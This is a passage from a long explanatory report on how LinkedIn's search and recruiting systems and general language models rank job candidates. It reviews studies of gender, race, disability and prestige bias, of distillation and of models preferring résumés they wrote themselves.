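A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two graders would differ by 1.5 grades on average by chance, a kappa of 0.73 means they differ by about 0.4 grades on average. For People Search, the product experts had a kappa of 0.83 with one another, and the o3 judge had a kappa of 0.77 with them.

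Using o3 to grade millions of results a day would cost too much, so LinkedIn trained a model with 8 billion parameters to imitate it at about 1/92 of the cost. Le and colleagues report that this smaller judge's agreement with humans is 0.73 in People Search. Borisyuk and colleagues report 0.77 for it, but Le and colleagues' more detailed account gives that figure for the o3 judge.

The o3 judge's score rose from 0.67 to 0.77, and the first improvement, to 0.71, came from changing the human grades. When the judge's grade differed from a person's, experts reviewed the case and sometimes decided that the judge's grade was right, for example because the person had missed an old job at the company named in the query. Correcting real mistakes is sensible, but it means that some of the later agreement comes from moving the human grades towards the judge's. The reviews also miss assumptions that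 the judge and the graders share, such as that a certain career path is a poor match, because matching grades don't trigger a review.

Le and colleagues write that profiles graded 3 or 4 make up the main results, while those graded 0 or 1 are automatically suppressed. Borisyuk and colleagues use the grades to train the model that retrieves profiles, and they treat even a 2 ("fair") as a negative example. The model learns to leave such people out, so a small change in the policy's wording could remove many people from the pool.

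Still, a written policy can reveal problems that clicks don't. When a fault damaged LinkedIn's job search, the share of poor matches among the top ten results rose by 40% in a week, while the ratio of dismissed jobs to applications hardly changed. Product staff can also argue about a written rule and change it, which is much harder to do with a preference implicit in millions of clicks.

### What members do, and whom they know

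LinkedIn still used members' behaviour to train its models. Alongside the relevance judge, Borisyuk and colleagues trained an engagement teacher, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that predicts what a searcher will do with each result. In People Search, the engagement labels it predicts are long profile views, connection requests, follows and messages.

The People Search experiments show how much each kind of information helps, as measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For connecting, AUROC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen profile that led to a connection above a randomly chosen one that didn't. Random scoring would give an AUROC of 0.5.

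| Model and information used | Connect | Message | Long look |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance model, query and profile only | 0.558 | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| Engagement model, query and profile only | 0.727 | 0.833 | 0.676 |
| + balanced data and ten times as much of it | 0.767 | 0.861 | 0.701 |
| + numerical features of the profile | 0.774 | 0.874 | 0.718 |
| + features of the searcher | 0.831 | 0.903 | 0.771 |
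| + network features | 0.908 | 0.933 | 0.797 |

Each row adds to the one above it, starting from the second. The prediction of connecting improves from 0.727 to 0.908, partly because of more data. Features of the searcher and the network account for the rise from 0.774 to 0.908, about three quarters of the total. The last step is the largest, and the added features include the size of a person's network, the number of links between that person and the searcher, and the number of connections they share.

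The model in the top row uses only how well a profile fits the query, and it predicts whom people connect with or message barely better than chance. This may be partly because members see results that the system has already selected as relevant, which leaves little difference in relevance to learn from. Still, among the results people see, fit and engagement are different things, so a system that ranks by both needs a weight for each.

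Mutual contacts are bound to predict a connection on LinkedIn, because people connect with those they already know or nearly know. The prediction does not measure whether well-connected people are better professionals. But the system uses it to rank people, so to the extent that the predicted chance of connecting counts, someone who shares contacts with the searcher will appear above an equally relevant stranger. Choosing connection as the target therefore gives an advantage to people with shared contacts, even if nobody at LinkedIn meant to reward them.

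Among IT workers on LinkedIn, women were less likely than men to have connections to Big Tech companies. If mutual contacts raise a person's rank in People Search, those women may appear lower when someone at such a company searches. The size of any such effect is unknown because Borisyuk and colleagues do not publish the weights that People Search gives to relevance and the different actions.

Connections count at the retrieval stage too, before the main ranker sees anyone. The retrieval score for a query *q* and a profile *d* is

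S(*q*, *d*) = *w*₀ cos(*q*, *d*) + *w*₁*f*₁(*q*, *d*) + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ(*q*, *d*)

The cosine measures how close the query and the profile are in meaning. The features *f* include network proximity and profile popularity, and training sets their weights *w* using relevance and engagement labels. Retrieval keeps 1,000 results from as many as 1.3 billion documents, and the main ranker reorders the top 250. If the weight on popularity is positive, a little-known person with a suitable profile could rank too low to be included.

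### Making the ranker small enough to use

The large models are too slow to run on every search, so LinkedIn trains a small model to imitate them, a method called distillation. The small ranker started with about 600 million parameters, which LinkedIn later cut to 375 million. It first learns to predict relevance from a teacher trained by the 8-billion-parameter judge, then learns to predict engagement from the other teacher. During the second stage, a small penalty keeps its relevance predictions from drifting.

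The student learns its teachers' probabilities as well as their yes-or-no answers. If the engagement teacher gives one profile a 60% chance of a long look and another 55%, the student learns that difference, although both would count as a "yes". This preserves useful uncertainty, but it also means a slight preference for one kind of profile can pass from teacher to student without changing any yes-or-no answer in the training data. As the earlier example with a strict cutoff showed, a slight preference can matter a lot when only the top few results get attention.

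The ranker reads summaries of profiles to save more time. In People Search, this cut the longest prompts from about 1,500 tokens, or pieces of words, to about 500. LinkedIn trained its member summariser with a reward that is zero unless the engagement teacher can correctly predict the member's next action from the summary. When it can, shorter and more accurate summaries get a higher reward. The reward therefore favours leaving out career details that don't help predict clicks, even if they might matter a lot to an employer.

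How LinkedIn measures success is also a choice about values. Le and colleagues credit their system with 0.25% more daily active users, and Borisyuk and colleagues report a gain of more than 1.2% for semantic search since its launch. The number of active users doesn't show who benefits, though an increase might mean that people are finding better jobs and contacts.

Neither team reports how much a degree, a famous employer or a career gap changes someone's score, and neither breaks down its results by gender, race or age. Sanjabi and Firooz's work on 360Brew doesn't report these either. The average figures don't show differences between groups, since a judge that agrees with people at 0.73 overall might agree much less on profiles from one country or one kind of career. LinkedIn could check this by grading more profiles from each group by hand, and it could estimate the value of a credential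 by changing one line of a profile and scoring it again.

### Hiring Assistant and the recruiter's own preferences

LinkedIn has since added an AI agent called Hiring Assistant to Recruiter. According to the recruiting newsletter ERE, LinkedIn began testing it with a handful of customers in October 2024 and released it generally as a paid add-on in September 2025. A recruiter uploads a job description and notes from the hiring manager. SHRM, the professional association for human resources, wrote when the product first appeared that the assistant converts these into qualifications and looks for matching profiles.

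The conversion is the first step that could introduce a norm. LinkedIn's Hari Srinivasan told Recruiting News Network that a recruiter's precise requirements may not match the language on people's profiles. Rewriting the requirements in more common terms can find people the original wording missed, but it could also favour members who use those terms over equally able members who don't.

The assistant then adapts to the recruiter. Srinivasan told SHRM that feedback would help it "continuously learn each recruiter's preferences". Josh Bersin's *LinkedIn Enters AI Agent Race With LinkedIn Hiring Assistant* (2024) describes a feature, "Experiential Memory", that stores a recruiter's searches and activity and uses them to tune later results. A recruiter can also ask for someone like a named person, and the assistant will analyse that person's role, skills and experience. If most of the engineers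 a team admires came from the same two companies, searches modelled on them are likely to find more people from those companies.

In an Atlassian (2025) article, LinkedIn's vice president of engineering, Prashanthi Padmanabhan, explains that the assistant shows the reasons for its vetting decisions and lets recruiters approve or reject its actions. Recruiters can then catch an invented qualification or a misunderstood requirement, but this check is much weaker against a preference the recruiter shares. If a recruiter rejects several people with career breaks for other reasons, an assistant that learns from those rejections might start ranking such people lower. A recruiter who is already wary of career breaks will probably find the new results sensible and approve them, which would reinforce the pattern.

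If a recruiter's feedback adjusts only that recruiter's results, their habits affect the applicants to their own jobs. If the feedback also trains a shared model, habits that many recruiters share could affect everyone. The Letter Two's *LinkedIn Enters AI Agent Space with New Hiring Assistant to Transform Recruiting* (2024) describes the assistant as trained mainly on LinkedIn's internal data and as learning from each recruiter's feedback, so both kinds of influence are possible.

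Early users of the assistant reviewed 62% fewer profiles, and their InMail acceptance rates rose by 73%, according to LinkedIn figures reported by Recruiting News Network. InMail acceptance is similar to the 2018 target, and neither measures job performance. When recruiters review fewer profiles, the assistant's choice of which profiles to show them matters more.

LinkedIn plans to go further with Hiring Assistant 2. In a preview quoted by the recruiting software vendor Noon (2026), LinkedIn promises "fit signals that reflect how you and your company hire", which would go beyond the qualifications in the job description. This comes close to making the company's past choices an explicit standard for future candidates, though an employer with good hiring habits might welcome it.

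### What members can keep out of training

LinkedIn has a setting called "Data for Generative AI Improvement", which lets it use a member's data to train models that write content. Fortune (2024) reported in September that the setting was on by default. LinkedIn did not yet apply it in Europe. LinkedIn changed its terms a year later, and the Icelandic government told users on its website, Ísland.is, that LinkedIn would start using their data for training on 3 November 2025 unless they switched the setting off.

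Open Terms Archive's *LinkedIn shares data with Microsoft and its subsidiaries to train AI models* found that LinkedIn had expanded the data listed in its terms to include work and volunteer experience, licences and certifications, the people and companies a member follows, and inferences about users. In Europe, the company relies on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that does not require consent but gives people a right to object. LinkedIn promised not to share the personal data of members in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK with affiliates such as Microsoft for generative AI training without further notice, according to Windows Latest's *LinkedIn AI training on personal data* (2025).

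Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises LinkedIn in the EU, required the company to report, within five months of starting training, on how well its safeguards were working.

The switch does not cover models that do not generate content, such as ranking models. LinkedIn's support page, as quoted in Tech.co's *How to Stop LinkedIn From Using Your Data to Train Its AI*, directs members to a separate objection form if they want to keep their data out of those models. Sanjabi and Firooz note that the language models in their work serve only ranking and recommendation, so turning off the switch would not opt a member out of training for a model like 360Brew.

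LinkedIn's position on job applications is less clear. DeleteMe's *How to Opt Out of LinkedIn AI Training* quotes LinkedIn as excluding private messages and "job application data attributable to a specific member" from AI training. Yet 360Brew's training data included members' job applications. The exclusion may apply only to models that generate content, or LinkedIn may regard the applications in 360Brew's data as no longer attributable to anyone. Sanjabi and Firooz removed details such as email addresses and telephone numbers. But when they gave the model the first 50 tokens of records from its training data, including profiles, it completed the rest more accurately as training went on.

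A successful objection would only keep a member's data out of training. The model could still rank that member using patterns it had learned from other people's data.

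## What general language models learn about careers from text

A general language model starts with text. During pretraining its only task is to predict the next token from the tokens before it, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce this quantity, added up over the whole body of text:

loss = −Σ log P(*w*ₜ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁)

Each *w* is a token, and the loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the token that came next. The formula has no term for jobs or merit, but if a newspaper article begins "She became the bank's youngest partner after a degree at", a model that has learned which universities tend to follow such words will predict the next token better than one that hasn't. Learning similar patterns also helps the model predict job advertisements, reference letters, obituaries and forum arguments about whether a two-year gap looks bad. By the end of training, the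 model has learned a lot about how people describe successful careers.

Written descriptions of careers are a poor guide to who does a job well. Writers mention famous employers more readily than obscure ones, and newspapers rarely profile people who are good at routine jobs, such as payroll clerks.

When an employer asks a language model for a "yes" or "no" on a résumé, the model calculates how probable "yes" is given the instruction, job description and résumé, rather than applying a stored list of hiring rules. Any association it learned from its training text can change that probability, even one unrelated to the job.

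### Career text in the training data

Most developers of commercial models don't publish their pretraining data, and there seems to be no public count of the résumés, professional profiles or career advice in it. The data certainly includes some such text. For *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga and colleagues collected almost 400,000 short professional biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. They trained models to guess people's occupations from the biographies. The gap in the models' accuracy between men and women followed each occupation's existing gender balance, even without names and pronouns. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes this pattern as directly relevant to résumé screening by language models.

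To link patterns in training text to a model's behaviour, researchers need a model whose training data they can search. OLMo is one, because its makers released its whole pretraining set, Dolma. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 100,000 Dolma documents for each of 220 occupations and counted how often male and female words appeared in the same sentence as the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. Homemaker had the highest female share, at 84.8%.

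They also measured how far each occupation was from an even split. With two genders, this distance is |*p* − 0.5|, where *p* is the female share of the gendered words. It averaged 0.37 for construction jobs, 0.32 for computing and mathematics, and 0.30 for management. A distance of 0.32 means a split of 82 to 18.

Healthcare support had a distance of only 0.01 from an even gender split in Dolma, although women hold most of those jobs in the United States. Dolma under-represented women compared with the actual workforce, so even a model that learned the text perfectly would reproduce the wrong gender balance across jobs.

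Thaler and colleagues then used 23 prompts about each occupation, such as the opening of a sentence about a typical day, to collect more than three million responses from three versions of OLMo. The base model's responses closely matched the proportions of men and women in Dolma, with slightly fewer women still. Changing the prompts or the sampling settings made little difference to the base model.

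Since the base model was trained on Dolma, the association must have come from there in some form. The study doesn't identify which documents produced it, and a thousand news stories about male engineers might matter more or less than one much-copied page of career advice. A model's use of "he" for an engineer also doesn't prove that it would score a female engineer lower. Establishing that link would require retraining the model without certain documents and comparing its hiring decisions, which is expensive.

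### What post-training changes

OLMo's post-trained versions wrote about women more often than the base model did, although the stereotyped pattern across occupations remained. (The base model had to finish sentences while the post-trained versions answered questions, so the prompts may explain some of the difference.)

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, compared the hiring decisions of base and post-trained models. They used public labour-market data to create résumés of candidates for 177 US occupations. Each résumé had eight versions, each stating a different combination of male or female, white or Black, and disabled or not. A model read the job's requirements and the résumés of two different candidates, then chose one by answering "1" or "2". Each of 29 models made 70,800 choices, and ten comparisons matched a post-trained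 model with its own base version.

Because the researchers had set every attribute themselves, they could estimate its weight with a regression:

log [P(select *i*) / P(select *j*)] = Σ β Δ*d* + δ Δ*X* + λ Δ*p*

The Δ terms are the differences between candidates *i* and *j* in demographic labels (*d*), qualifications (*X*) and résumé order (*p*). Each β measures how much one label shifts the choice when qualifications and order stay the same.

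The base models' choices hardly depended on qualifications. The post-trained models responded strongly to qualifications, but also to demographic labels. They chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, an effect about as large as that of an extra year of education. They chose Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones.

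| Weight in the decision | Increase from base to post-trained | Multiple of the base weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qualifications | 235% to 352% | 3.4 to 4.5 |
| Advantage for women | 396% | 5.0 |
| Advantage for Black candidates | 413% | 5.1 |
| Penalty for disabled candidates | 152% | 2.5 |

The base models may have learned more about good candidates than their choices reflect. A base model continues text, and it may not use much of what it has learned when it picks "1" or "2" at the end of a long prompt. Post-training teaches models to treat such a prompt as a question and answer it. If that were all it did, every weight should grow by about the same factor. Every weight in the table did grow, but the advantages for women and Black candidates grew somewhat more than the weights on qualifications, and the disability penalty grew less, so post-training probably also changed how the models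 treat particular groups.

The direction of the racial effect also makes simple copying of employers unlikely. In the past experiments that Wang and colleagues use as a benchmark, Black applicants received 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified white ones. (The racial gaps that Gao and colleagues measured also changed between generations of models.)

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the post-training data of Olmo 3, a later model in the OLMo family. They searched the 110,295 examples meant to teach the model safe behaviour and found mentions of disability in 4.6%, race in 5.1% and gender in 5.8%. The gap was wider among examples that argued for a group's equal standing, where disability appeared 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race. This would fit a model that has learned to favour women and Black candidates but not disabled ones. However, the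 comparison covers only three groups, and disability differs from race and gender in other ways, such as employers' worries about the cost of adjustments. Retraining the model with more examples about disability would be a much stronger test.

An older study suggests that post-training can leave in place a model's associations with a signal that nobody labels, such as dialect. In *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions about People Based on Their Dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) showed language models statements in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race, and measured which occupations the models associated with the speaker. The models, which ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Training on human feedback had made the models' explicit statements about Black people more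 favourable but had not removed the associations with the dialect.

Those models are now several generations old, so the size of the effect may be quite different today. But the result shows why a test with explicit labels, like that of Wang and colleagues, isn't enough to establish how a model treats a group. Dialect is rare in résumés but may be common in the written answers and interview transcripts that some employers also score.

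### Learning from an employer's past decisions

An employer that wants a general language model to hire more like its own recruiters could fine-tune it on their past decisions. Published experiments that do this and then examine what the model learned to favor are hard to find. LinkedIn's 360Brew comes fairly close, but LinkedIn's engineers did not report what it learned to favor.

To test what a model learns from recruiters' decisions, researchers could fine-tune one copy on résumés with the real decisions and another on the same résumés with the decisions shuffled. If they then gave both copies pairs of résumés that differed in one credential, any difference between the copies' answers would come from the recruiters' choices. Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning would not be enough, because fine-tuning on any set of résumés could change its answers, even if the decisions were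 meaningless.

Models can also pick up patterns from past decisions without any change to their parameters. Sky TG24's *Quando l'AI discrimina nei colloqui di lavoro* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago had language models select staff in a simulation. The ethnic groups in it were invented, so the models could not have learned stereotypes about them from the web. The models still sorted the groups into different kinds of job, and were worse in this respect than people.

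Suppose two groups are equally able, and a model happens to place someone from the first group as an engineer and someone from the second as a carer. Both do well. If the model keeps repeating these placements, it will soon have a long record of successful engineers from the first group and no evidence about engineers from the second. This is the selective labels problem again, except that the model has created the record itself. It could affect any hiring assistant that uses its earlier placements to choose the next candidate.

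### The résumés that models write

When a model writes a résumé for someone it knows little about, the details it invents are evidence of what it associates with that kind of person. For *The Silicon Ceiling* (2024), Armstrong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write résumés for names that signalled gender and race. The women's résumés showed less experience. Résumés for Asian and Hispanic names more often contained signs of immigration, such as foreign degrees or English as a second language, although the prompts had not mentioned immigration. Wan and colleagues (2023) found that models writing reference letters used warmer language for women and wrote less about their achievements.

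Guilbeault and colleagues (2025) extended this to age in *Nature*. Walsh, writing for the University of California, reports that ChatGPT wrote nearly 40,000 résumés for them and made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average, with less work experience. When ChatGPT rated applicants, it gave older men higher ratings. Stanford News (2025) notes that these differences appeared even when the initial information was the same.

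The researchers also examined 1.4 million online images and videos. Women again looked younger than men in these, especially in high-status, well-paid occupations. Because ChatGPT's résumés show the same distortion, web data is a plausible source of it, though the researchers did not trace it through ChatGPT's training data as Thaler and colleagues could with OLMo.

*Automating Inequality?*, published in *PNAS* on 16 November 2026, followed résumés from writing to screening. It came out of a project at Bocconi University in Milan that Elass (2024) had preregistered in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*. In the registered design, the researchers tell a model that the jobseeker is a woman or a man, or they don't mention gender.

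The six models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, xAI's Grok 4.1, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2, according to *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian account of the paper. They wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations in the US labour market, or 60 per occupation from each model. The women's résumés put more emphasis on friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, the sort of work that rarely leads to promotion.

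The researchers then removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, and trained a classifier to predict from the remaining words whether the model had written for a man or a woman. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. An employer who anonymised these résumés would therefore leave most of the gender signal in place. But models had written these résumés specifically for men or women, and Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) points out that the 81% does not measure how well an employer could identify the gender of real applicants.

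When the models scored candidates in the screening stage, the average difference between men and women across all occupations was close to zero. However, women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where women hold less than 10% of the jobs, and higher by about as much where women hold more than 80%. These gaps cancel out in the average, so an auditor who looked only at the average might approve the system.

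The researchers also simulated who would pass a first screening. In the occupations with the fewest women, women's chance of passing was 4.8 percentage points lower than men's.

Some of the gap came from the gender label alone, because models scored the same document differently when the researchers swapped "female" for "male". The wording that models had chosen for men and women also affected the scores. If a woman used one of these models to write her application, both the qualities it emphasised and her gender label could therefore lower the score it gave her.

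The models also recommended lower pay for women, by 1.6% on average when the prompt stated the applicant's gender. On a monthly salary of $5,000, that difference is about $79, and it rose to about $186 in occupations where the real pay gap is especially large. When the researchers signalled gender with a name instead, five of the six models still recommended less for women in those occupations, while GPT 5.4 recommended more.

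Giving the models detailed information about a candidate's education and experience made the résumés they wrote for men and women more alike, presumably because it left them less to invent, but it did not remove the bias in scoring. Asking for gender neutrality changed very little. Telling the models to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, regardless of occupation.

Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School, an outside expert quoted in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), compares the models to a mirror of the labour market, which penalises women where they are a minority and men where they are. He thinks this explains why earlier studies contradicted one another, since a study's result would depend on its mix of occupations. The project's own results have also varied. The 2024 abstract of *Generative AI and Labor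 Market Discrimination*, by Elass, Gauthier and colleagues, reported that models discriminated against women, particularly strongly in male-dominated occupations. The project found the near-zero average later, with newer models.

Not every finding fits the description of models as a mirror. Wang and colleagues found that every post-trained model they tested favoured women on average, and more so in better-paid occupations. Their models chose between two candidates whose résumés used deliberately neutral wording, whereas the Bocconi models scored résumés that models had written for a specified gender. The two studies also used mostly different models. Nobody has yet run both designs on the same models, so it is unclear which of these differences matters.

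The Bocconi experiments were in English and did not involve real applicants, so they can't show how many women have lost interviews this way.

### Models prefer their own writing

Many jobseekers now use a language model to write their résumés, and an employer may use the same model to read them. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether this gives those jobseekers an advantage. They had seven language models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3-70B, produce new versions of 2,245 résumés that people had written on a résumé-building platform before generative AI became common. Each model then evaluated its own versions against the human originals or against other models' versions.

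A model's tendency to favour text that it wrote itself is called self-preference. Xu and colleagues measure it by adapting standard fairness metrics, which compare how often an evaluator selects members of two groups. Here the "groups" are the evaluator's own text and everyone else's:

bias = P(chosen | evaluator wrote it) − P(chosen | someone else wrote it)

Zero means no preference, and 100% means that the model always picks its own version. Against human-written résumés, the bias ranged from 67% to 82% across the major models, after controlling for the quality of the content. These figures are easy to misread as the share of comparisons that the model's own version won. In a simple choice between two versions, a model that picks its own a share *p* of the time has a bias of *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. A bias of 67% then means that it picks its own version about 84% of the time, and 82%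 means about 91%. (The control for quality makes this conversion approximate.)

Xu and colleagues also simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified candidates with human-written résumés. If candidates with human-written résumés had a 10% chance, those who used the employer's model would have a 12.3% to 16% chance. The advantage was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting, and smaller in agriculture and the arts. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* reports a similar preference for AI-written CVs in commercial tools.

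The models' preference for résumés written by the same software is hard to call a view about what makes a good employee, since no employer would defend it as a criterion. Good writing is a more defensible criterion, and human employers respond to it too. Xu and colleagues cite Wiles and colleagues (2025), who found that algorithmic help with writing a résumé improved the text and increased hiring. Some of the models' preference might therefore be a general preference for good writing. The control for quality should remove part of that effect, but writing quality and style are difficult to separate.

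Comparisons between models support the idea that style matters. GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3-70B showed no consistent preference for their own text over other models' text, so they may favour the way language models write in general, rather than text they recognise as their own. DeepSeek-V3 was the exception, preferring its own versions to LLaMA's with a bias of 69% and to GPT-4o's with a bias of 28%.

Xu and colleagues put more weight on self-recognition. They cite Panickssery and colleagues (2024), who found that models better at identifying their own text also favour it more. When Xu and colleagues told the evaluators to ignore a résumé's origin, or combined their votes with those of smaller models that recognise their own text less well, the bias against human résumés fell by 17% to 63%. But the instruction also told the models to concentrate on substance, which could reduce the influence of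 style even in a model that did not recognise its own text.

Familiarity could produce the same results without recognition. A model's own text consists of words that it found probable, and researchers measure how improbable a text is to a model with its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(loss / *N*)

The loss is the quantity that pretraining reduces, and *N* is the number of tokens. Text has low perplexity when the model can predict it easily. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) found that models rated low-perplexity text more highly than people did, whether or not the models had written it. On this account, GPT-4o would rate DeepSeek-V3's résumés highly because the two models learned from similar text and write in similar ways.

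Which explanation is right matters a lot for applicants. If models favour text they recognise as their own, an employer could avoid much of the problem by screening with a model that few applicants use. If they favour predictable text, switching models wouldn't help much, and people with unusual writing styles or careers could be scored lower even when no applicant has used AI. Researchers could check this with the human-written résumés alone, by testing whether an evaluator gives lower scores to those that are harder for it to predict when the qualifications are the same.

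## Which credentials and career histories models reward

A résumé's score also depends on the facts in it, such as a degree, a past employer or a two-year break from work. The implicit weight of a fact is how much the score changes when that fact changes and everything else stays the same. Real résumés are poor for measuring this weight because their facts tend to be correlated. For example, people with master's degrees may also have worked for bigger companies. Researchers therefore run factorial experiments, in which they invent candidates and vary many of their attributes independently.

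### How one model scored freelance developers

In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) ran a large experiment of this kind at Malt, the European freelance marketplace where they work. They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, an inexpensive Google model that Malt used. The model is now several generations old.

Researchers created 10,800 profiles of web developers in France. The profiles varied in skills, years of experience, daily rate, working arrangements, reputation on Malt, past employer and education, and each had a first name that suggested a European man, a European woman or an Arab man. The profiles covered every combination of these attributes (a full factorial design), so developers with one year of experience were as likely to have a master's degree as those with nine.

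The researchers matched every profile with 16 project briefs. Each brief offered €400 a day and asked for five years of experience with particular programming tools. The briefs differed in other ways, such as the size of the client and whether the developer had to work on site. For each of the 172,800 pairs, Gemini estimated the chance of a hire on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers then fitted this regression:

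score = *α* + Σ *βx* + Σ *γm* + *ε*

Here *α* is the score of a reference candidate, a man with a European name, a master's degree and an excellent reputation who meets every requirement in the brief. Each *x* is a fact about the freelancer, such as having only a bachelor's degree, and each *m* is a mismatch with the brief, such as too little experience. The regression finds the weights *β* and *γ* that bring the predicted scores closest to the actual ones, and *ε* is the remaining error. Because the attributes vary independently, each weight is the average effect of changing one attribute alone.

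| Difference from the reference candidate | Change in score |
| --- | --- |
| One year of experience instead of five | −2.25 |
| No track record on Malt | −1.2 |
| Skills far from those requested | −0.7 |
| Only one completed project on Malt | −0.56 |
| Wants remote work, but the job is on site | −0.5 |
| Skills close to those requested | −0.3 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of master's | −0.06 |
| Past work in a different industry | −0.05 |
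| Past work at a small company | −0.04 |
| Nine years of experience instead of five | +0.07 |
| Woman's name or Arabic name | about 0 |

This sum explained 90% of the variation in the scores. A method that also allowed for interactions between attributes explained 93%, so Gemini behaved almost as if it were adding up points.

The size of a weight depends partly on how large a change the researchers tested. Cutting experience from five years to one is a large change that leaves the candidate short of a requirement in the brief, whereas replacing a master's with a bachelor's is a smaller change, and no brief required a master's. The table therefore doesn't show that Gemini would ignore education for a job that required a particular degree.

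Gemini lowered the scores of freelancers who charged more than €400, as one would expect, but oddly also of those who charged less. A developer who asked for €300 lost about 0.48 points, nearly as much as one who refused to come to the office. One of Gemini's justifications was that a low rate "may indicate limited experience", although the profile stated the developer's experience. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that people may also charge less as a strategy or because they need work urgently. Still, Gemini's task was to estimate how likely a hire was, not how good the developer was. If real clients avoid cheap freelancers, the lower score could be accurate, even if the clients' habit is questionable.

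With these weights we can work out a score by hand. The reference candidate's score is about 8.4. (Hoffmann and colleagues describe a difference of 0.026 points as 0.31%, which implies that figure.) Take a developer with nine years of experience, a bachelor's degree and exactly the right skills, who is new to Malt and asks for €300 a day:

8.4 + 0.07 − 0.06 − 1.2 − 0.48 = 6.73

Asking for €400 instead would add 0.48 points, eight times as much as a master's degree. Completing one project on Malt would add 0.64. But the developer needs a client to complete a project, and a low score makes finding one harder.

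### Different standards for different groups

Names had almost no effect on the average score, but they slightly changed how much other attributes counted. Hoffmann and colleagues measured this by adding regression terms that let each attribute's weight differ between groups. Among perfectly matched candidates, men with Arabic names scored 0.026 points lower than men with European names. Their penalty for too little experience was 0.071 points smaller, so among inexperienced developers they scored 0.045 points higher. Their penalty for having no track record on Malt was 0.068 points larger, so among newcomers to the platform they scored 0.094 points lower. Women lost fewer points than men for inexperience or for having only a bachelor's degree, but more for charging too little or coming from another industry.

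Hoffmann and colleagues call these "fundamentally different evaluation criteria", which seems too strong for differences of less than a tenth of a point. Differences that small would change the outcome only for candidates with nearly equal scores. As in the Bocconi experiments, the differences were not visible in the average scores.

The results also varied with the task and the occupation. When Gemini ranked three profiles instead of scoring them separately, skills became by far the most important attribute. Experience and reputation counted for less, while education, the prestige of past employers and names counted for more. This may be because small differences help separate similar candidates. When the researchers repeated the scoring experiment with profiles of people who write web content for search engines, women's names did lower the average score.

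### Experience against education

Experience also counted for much more than education in the post-trained models that Wang and colleagues tested. The weights are in log odds, so a weight of *β* multiplies the odds that a model chooses the candidate by *e* to the power *β*. A year of experience has a weight of 0.52 and a year of education 0.12. If a model is otherwise equally likely to choose either of two candidates, an extra year of experience raises one candidate's chance from 50% to about 63%, and an extra year of education raises it to 53%. Four years of education have a weight of 0.49, slightly less than one year of experience.

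A grade average one standard deviation higher had a weight of 0.47, almost as much as a year of work experience. Experience mattered less in better-paid occupations.

Candidates who had never had a job were at a severe disadvantage. Having no work history had a weight of −3.64, although each year of education reduced the penalty by about 0.09. This is partly because the researchers' résumés described general skills only under past jobs, so candidates who had never worked had none to show. Real résumés are often written the same way. Gemini similarly penalized freelancers without a track record.

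### Do models reward prestige?

These weights concern how much education someone has, not where they got it. Language models have also learned to associate particular universities with particular careers. Ranjan and Gupta (2024), in *Evaluation of LLMs Biases Towards Elite Universities*, asked three models to invent employees of Google, Meta and Microsoft. For every 100 invented employees, the models mentioned Stanford, MIT, Berkeley or Harvard about 72 times, compared with fewer than 9 on LinkedIn. Someone with two elite degrees counts twice in this figure. This doesn't show whether the models would give graduates of other universities lower scores.

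In *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) took 400 real pairs of a job description and a résumé, changed the applicant's name and college, and had 12 models rate each match from 1 to 10. The college affected scores in more of the 40 occupations than gender or race did. With LLaMA 3.1, the college affected scores in 40% of occupations, twice the share with LLaMA 3.

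However, that count includes effects in either direction. Several older models scored graduates of historically Black colleges higher than Ivy League graduates. For LLaMA-1, the difference reached almost half a point in one group of occupations. LLaMA 3.1's average scores for Ivy League graduates differed by less than 0.04 points from its average scores for graduates of historically Black or women's colleges, and GPT-4o's average differences were practically zero. Averages can hide opposite effects in different occupations, but these results are not evidence of a general preference for the Ivy League.

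*When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) counted how often a prestige signal changed a model's decision. Eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged pairs of cases that differed only in a detail such as "MIT" versus "State University". In hiring, 10.9% of the decisions changed, against about 5% when the only difference was punctuation or a synonym. Changing names or other demographic details had no more effect than these trivial edits. But the 10.9% comes from only about 110 pairs, or roughly 12 changed decisions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 18%. The count also includes any decisions that changed in favor of the less prestigious credential.

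### Separating the university from its country

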